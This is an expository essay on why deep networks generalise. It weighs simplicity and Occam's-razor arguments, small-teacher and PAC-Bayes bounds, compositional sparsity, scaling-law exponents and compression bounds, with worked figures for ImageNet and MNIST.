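In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues raised a similar objection to a family of recent explanations. They start from the classical theorems, in which a low-capacity hypothesis class has a small generalisation gap under every distribution, whether or not its functions are simple. For example, the finite-class theorem gives the same guarantee for six tables of coin flips as for the six functions that copy or negate one bit, because both classes have six members. They quote Judea Pearl, who observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental".

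Recent explanations of generalisation start from a function class with high capacity. Their proponents argue that training favours some interpolators over others, such as those with small weights or smooth outputs, that these are the simple ones, and that simple functions predict better. Mikhail Belkin, for example, calls choosing the smoothest function that fits the data "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem showing that simple functions predict better. They also point out that how simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it, so the choice of language is part of the assumption. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial claim about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

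Classical theory also needs an assumption about the data, because a small class may contain no good function. In that case, a high training error shows the problem, but a network that can fit any labels can reach a low training error whether or not the assumption holds.

### What the theorems prove without a teacher

The Guess and Check theorem does link generalisation to a property of a single function, the teacher's probability under the prior, p̃, although its proof uses a small class of random draws. Here too, the teacher does not have to be simple. If a prior gave a particular table of coin flips a probability of 1/1,000, Guess and Check could learn that table from about 460 examples, with an error of at most 5% and 99% confidence.

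Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a uniform prior over the parameters of a standard network favours narrow teachers. This fills part of the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, but the result is about networks and does not establish whether the labels of a real dataset come from a narrow teacher.

One can partly avoid that question. Let p(y) be the probability that a network drawn from the prior fits the training labels. Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, used a short PAC-Bayes argument to reprove the Guess and Check result. An intermediate step shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a randomly drawn interpolator has

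population error ≤ (ln(1/p(y)) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This inequality assumes i.i.d. examples but no teacher. Since p(y) is at least p̃, a small teacher is one possible reason for a large p(y). With random labels, p(y) is typically around 2⁻ⁿ or lower, so the bound is useless.

In principle, then, the training set alone can show whether the prior suits the labels. Guess and Check takes about 1/p(y) draws on average, so counting the draws would give an estimate of p(y). In practice p(y) is far too small to measure this way. A bound of 10% with 50,000 examples allows p(y) to be as low as about 10⁻²¹⁷¹. Even a successful measurement would not explain why the labels suit the prior.

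### Is the world simple?

Real labels may follow simple rules because the world does. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued in 2017 that physics has features that small networks can exploit, such as symmetry and mostly local interactions. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such general simplicity is a strong metaphysical assumption. The assumption is meant to explain the success of machine learning, which makes that success questionable as evidence for it.

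Simple physical laws also do not guarantee simple labels. The computers that produce cryptographic labels follow the same physics as everything else, yet no efficient learner can predict those labels if the cryptography is secure.

A more precise version of the defence uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards functions of this kind, an argument Wilson built on in 2025. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes this bias in the networks. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, while the prior probability of each falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects cancel, so complicated functions do not dominate the prior through their number alone. The paper could not calculate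 the corresponding probabilities for large image classifiers, and argues from their similarity to a simpler system.

A strong guarantee requires very low complexity. Blier and Ollivier's code for the CIFAR-10 labels was far shorter than random labels would need, but even a network description of that length would give only a weak guarantee. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so labels generated by a cryptographic function count as simple.

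### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio and colleagues have proposed a different property that real tasks might share. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if it can be built from at most polynomially many parts in d, each depending on only a few variables. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) proves that every efficiently computable function has this property. The proof turns a program into a Boolean circuit. Each gate has few inputs, and an efficient program needs only polynomially many gates.

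A deep network can compute each part of such a circuit in turn, so its size need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If recognising a dog in a photograph is efficiently computable, some network of polynomial size can do it. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) conjectures that CIFAR and ImageNet are compositional tasks, and that this is one of three reasons convolutional networks generalise on them.

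But the theorem covers too many functions to explain why learning succeeds. Parity is efficiently computable, and so are the cryptographic functions that no fast algorithm can learn. A polynomial number of parts can also be enormous. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input dimension d is 150,528. A circuit with d² gates would have over 22 billion, more than 17,000 for every training image in ImageNet, and a small-teacher bound would give no useful guarantee at that size.

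*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) quotes an earlier admission by Poggio and colleagues that their argument does not explain why practical problems should have this structure. They conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex imposes it and that language reflects it. This is plausible for labels that people supply, since a person who calls a picture "dog" is a teacher whose brain is a neural network. The brain is not a small network, though, and the conjecture does not specify how small a network could produce the same labels.

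The same paper offers a counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of several others, which does not reduce to a few functions of a few inputs. However, a computer can approximate the path for a limited time by adding up forces between pairs of masses, step by step. Each operation has few inputs, so the example is not a clear exception under the polynomial definition. It does count against the stronger claim that a small number of parts is always enough, and a small teacher requires something like that claim.

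Even a function with few parts may take many examples to learn. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) bounds the number of examples needed to learn functions built as trees of simple operations. The bound depends less on the number of possible trees than on how strongly each operation can amplify changes in its inputs. This amplification multiplies from level to level, so the bound can grow exponentially with the tree's depth. The bound stays moderate when the operations are smooth and amplify little, which is likely, according to the paper, in models of physical systems.

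### Images, datasets and other domains

A narrower defence covers only particular kinds of data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Batterman and Woodward's 2025 argument that real images follow very specific probability distributions. Image statistics have power-law scaling and correlations among more than two pixels at a time, and deep networks are good at finding and using this structure. Researchers can test this claim because it is about images.

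However, the statistics of images can't explain generalisation by themselves, since Zhang and colleagues' networks did not generalise when the same images had random labels. The labels have to depend on the structure that the network finds. Goldt and colleagues' experiments on easy and hard examples also suggested this.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider how people make datasets. Someone chooses the categories, collects examples and standardises their format, which may unintentionally leave simple patterns for a network to find. ImageNet's categories, for instance, are ones that people can recognise from a photograph. The explanation is weaker for internet text, where people do much less to construct the data.

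Simplicity may be a good assumption in some domains but a bad one in others. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm learn a network's activation function for a given task. On image tasks, the best activation functions it found were nearly identical to ReLU and its smooth variant GeLU. On several other tasks, different activation functions performed better, and these made complicated functions more probable under the prior. Sterkenburg and colleagues give tabular data as an example.

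In a small-teacher theorem, which teachers are small depends on the activation function. The results of Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks suit images well but that some tabular datasets have a smaller teacher in another architecture. The results do not measure the size of any teacher, and a better activation function might also help by making training easier. Still, they make it hard to defend the small-teacher assumption as a single fact about real data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also warns that too strong a bias towards simplicity makes complicated functions hard to find, and it treats simplicity as one of many biases that networks probably have.

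### How small ImageNet's teacher would have to be

Buzaglo and colleagues took the test errors of two trained networks and calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to account for those errors. They used δ = 0.05 and two-bit parameters, which are precise enough to keep the networks' accuracy within half a percentage point. They then narrowed every layer of the teacher by the same factor until the bound matched the size of ImageNet's training set.

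| Student | Test error | Teacher's width relative to the student's | Teacher's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30% | 1/8 | about 241,000 |
| ResNet50 | 25% | 1/20 | about 159,000 |

For ResNet18, with 1.28 million examples and an error of 30%, a rough calculation shows that −ln p̃ can be at most about 384,000. Each two-bit parameter with a required value adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to −ln p̃, so the bound allows about 277,000 required values. Most of these describe the teacher, and the rest switch off the student's spare channels. The limit is lower for ResNet50 because its error is lower, and ResNet50 also has more channels to switch off.

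Buzaglo and colleagues note that the teacher for ResNet18 has up to 64 channels per layer and can compute very complicated functions. But the theorem requires the teacher to match every ImageNet label, including any that are wrong. ResNet18 itself has about 11.7 million parameters and misclassifies 30% of test images. The teacher would have to make no errors with a fiftieth as many parameters, and the calculation gives no evidence that such a network exists.

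The assumption is easier to believe if the teacher can make mistakes. If the teacher has 10% error and the student should reach 30% error, the Guess and Check bound for imperfect teachers allows only about 18,500 required two-bit values, including those that switch off spare channels. A better bound from Dziugaite and Roy allows about 46,000.

### A bound for imperfect teachers

Dziugaite and Roy replaced Guess and Check with a draw from the Gibbs posterior, which does not insist on a perfect fit. It multiplies the prior probability of each network by

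exp(−λ · training error)

and rescales the results. Larger values of λ favour lower training errors more strongly, and in the limit only the best-fitting networks remain. Gradient descent with suitable added noise also approaches this distribution in the long run, so it is somewhat closer to practice than drawing networks until one fits.

The temperature of a Gibbs posterior is 1/λ. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025) points out that most earlier bounds become vacuous when λ exceeds the number of examples. This is correct for random labels but too pessimistic for easier data, so a useful bound there has to depend on the data. In Dziugaite and Roy's bound, that dependence comes from the teachers that the data allow:

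1. Let Z be the average of exp(−λ · training error) over networks drawn from the prior. A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the student's error in terms of −(ln Z)/λ, which is small if many networks fit well.
2. Pick any teacher, with training error q. If copying it fixes m parameters, students that copy it have a total prior probability of at least Q⁻ᵐ. They alone contribute at least Q⁻ᵐ · exp(−λq) to Z.
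3. Therefore −(ln Z)/λ is at most q + (m ln Q)/λ.

For a suitable λ, the student's population error is then at most

q + 2c/n + √(2cq/n), where c = m ln Q + ln(1/δ),

provided that this comes to less than 1/2. If the teacher is perfect, only 2c/n remains, which falls as 1/n. If it is not, the square root matters too. The 46,000 values for ImageNet come from setting q to 10% and c/n to 5%, which makes each of the three terms 10%.

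Step 2 works for any teacher, so the teacher with the best compromise between accuracy and size determines the bound. We don't need to know which teacher that is, and no teacher has to be the true source of the labels. The argument now assumes only that some small network predicts the labels fairly well, which is much weaker and easier to check than the assumption that a small network produced them.

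Dziugaite and Roy tried this on MNIST using a network with 3,167 parameters and an error of 14.5%. The bound would be 37.4% if they could round the parameters to four bits without loss, which they had not attempted. Guessing gives an error of 90%, so the bound is informative, but it is far above the error of a good MNIST classifier. They acknowledge that their bounds are tightest when the student is no larger than the teacher. The bounds therefore do little to explain why very wide students do well.

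### Reading complexity from learning curves

The trade-off between accuracy and size suggests a way to measure the complexity of data. Dziugaite and Roy define C(ε) as the number of parameters in the smallest network whose population error is within ε of the lowest possible. C(ε) depends on the dataset and never decreases as ε shrinks.

If the lowest possible error is zero, their bound becomes, up to constants and the terms with Q and δ,

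ε + C(ε)/n + √(ε · C(ε)/n)

for whichever ε makes it smallest. A larger teacher lowers the first term and raises the second. They balance when C(ε) = εn, where the square root also equals ε. If C(ε) = ε^(−p), this happens at ε = n^(−1/(p+1)), so the error falls as a power of the number of examples.

| Smallest teacher, C(ε) | Bound on the error, up to constants | Examples needed to halve the bound |
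|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, even for ε = 0 | 1/n | 2 times as many |
| 1/ε | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| ε^(−9) | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |
| e^(1/ε) | about 1/ln n | about the square of the current number |

The measured errors of real networks often fall roughly as a power of the dataset size n, a relationship called a scaling law. Earlier theories mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that exponents for real applications usually lie between −0.07 and −0.35. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem predicts that errors fall as 1/n if a perfect teacher of fixed size exists, and Dziugaite and Roy list the mismatch with measured exponents among their criticisms of it.

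They also use the mismatch to estimate complexity. If the complexity C(ε) grew no faster than ε^(−p), the error would fall at least as fast as n^(−1/(p+1)). So if the error falls more slowly, the complexity must grow faster than ε^(−p). An error exponent of −0.35 rules out values of p below about 1.9, and −0.07 rules out values below about 13.

Dziugaite and Roy illustrate the consequences with C(ε) = ε^(−9), for which the best teacher grows with the dataset, roughly as n^0.9. Ignoring constants, it has about 250,000 parameters for a million examples and about 60 billion for a trillion. On this picture, the best approximation changes with the size of the dataset and is only moderately smaller than the dataset, so no single small teacher produces the labels.

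### Why a slow curve can mislead

The inference assumes that trained networks do at least as well as draws from the Gibbs posterior. If training misses good solutions, the curve reflects the algorithm as well as the data. For parity, C(0) is small, but gradient descent does no better than chance when inputs are long. Estimating the teacher's complexity from that flat curve would give a value that is far too large.

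Slow power laws also appear when the labels come from a finite teacher. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) trained students on data from a deep teacher network and varied the teacher's number of inputs, d. The loss fell with the number of examples roughly as n^(−4/d). C(ε) can't exceed the size of the teacher, however small ε is, but for 16 inputs the exponent is −0.25, from which one would infer that C(ε) grows faster than ε^(−p) for every p below 3. The experiments may not have used enough examples for the faster decline to begin, or training may have done worse than a Gibbs posterior would. They also measured a loss, which need not fall at the same rate as the classification error.

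*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* proposes a geometric explanation for the 4/d rule, in which networks map the data onto a surface with d dimensions and divide it into smaller and smaller regions. Halving the width of the regions takes more of them when d is larger, so the loss falls more slowly. The exponent would then depend on how many ways the inputs can vary, and we could learn little from it about the rule that labels them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) objects that networks also learn features that reflect the structure of the data, and describes the cause of scaling laws as unclear.

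Label noise also makes C(ε) hard to measure, because Dziugaite and Roy define it relative to the lowest possible error, which nobody knows for photographs. If that error is 5%, the measured error flattens out near 5%, which looks like growing complexity. *What Lies Beneath the Curve?* avoids this problem by using generative networks to produce realistic images for which the exact probability of each label is known. The part of the error that learning can remove followed a power law and kept shrinking after the total loss had levelled off. ResNets followed clean power laws, while vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, stalled when data were scarce. The data were the same, so the curves depend on the architecture as well as on the data's complexity.

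Some evidence supports the idea that teacher size affects how much data training needs. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), transformers large enough to represent the target learned tasks of increasing size from three families. Larger tasks generally required more examples. But in two of the families, larger tasks also had larger alphabets, so the experiments could not isolate the effect of teacher size.

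Scaling laws give reason to doubt that today's benchmarks have a perfect teacher small enough for the theorem to explain the observed errors. They cannot rule one out, because nobody knows how much of the slow decline in error comes from the data and how much from training.

### Finding a short description

To use a compression bound, a researcher tries to produce a short description of the labels from a trained network, rather than assuming that one exists. The researcher fixes a code before seeing the data, trains the network, and compresses it, for example by rounding its parameters. If the compressed network takes k bits and still fits all n examples, its population error is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, as for the shortest-description rule. Similar bounds apply if it makes some training errors. Buzaglo and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which requires only that some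 compressed network exists and does not require compressing the student.

The network has to be compressed heavily for the bound to be useful. ResNet50 has about 25.6 million parameters, so storing each in two bits takes about 51 million bits, or 40 per ImageNet training image. Even with a perfect fit to the training data, the sharper form of the bound, about 1 − 2^(−k/n), guarantees an error below 50% only if k is less than one bit per image. To guarantee an error below 90%, which is still better than guessing among 1,000 classes, k must be less than about 3.3 bits per image.

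In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers in *PAC-Bayes compression bounds so tight that they can explain generalization*. They extended the method to language models in 2024, treating each document as one example because neighbouring words in a text are not independent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute that such bounds are a complete explanation. The bounds are tight only if networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this compressibility to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, but that assumption needs defending.

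Part of this criticism does not apply to the guarantee itself. Once someone has compressed the network, k is measured, and the bound holds whatever the reason for its value. With random labels the compression would almost certainly fail, so a short description is evidence that the labels follow a pattern. But the criticism is right that the measurement does not explain why photographs and their labels allow a short description when most labellings don't. The guarantee covers only the compressed network, which may predict less well than the original.

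A compressed network with a known test error also gives an upper bound on Dziugaite and Roy's measure of complexity. If the lowest possible error on MNIST is close to zero, their small network implies that C(0.145) is at most about 3,167 parameters. A smaller network may exist even if attempts to compress a network further, or to train a small one, fail. The networks found so far for ImageNet are either too large for the small-teacher bound or too inaccurate to be the perfect teacher it assumes.
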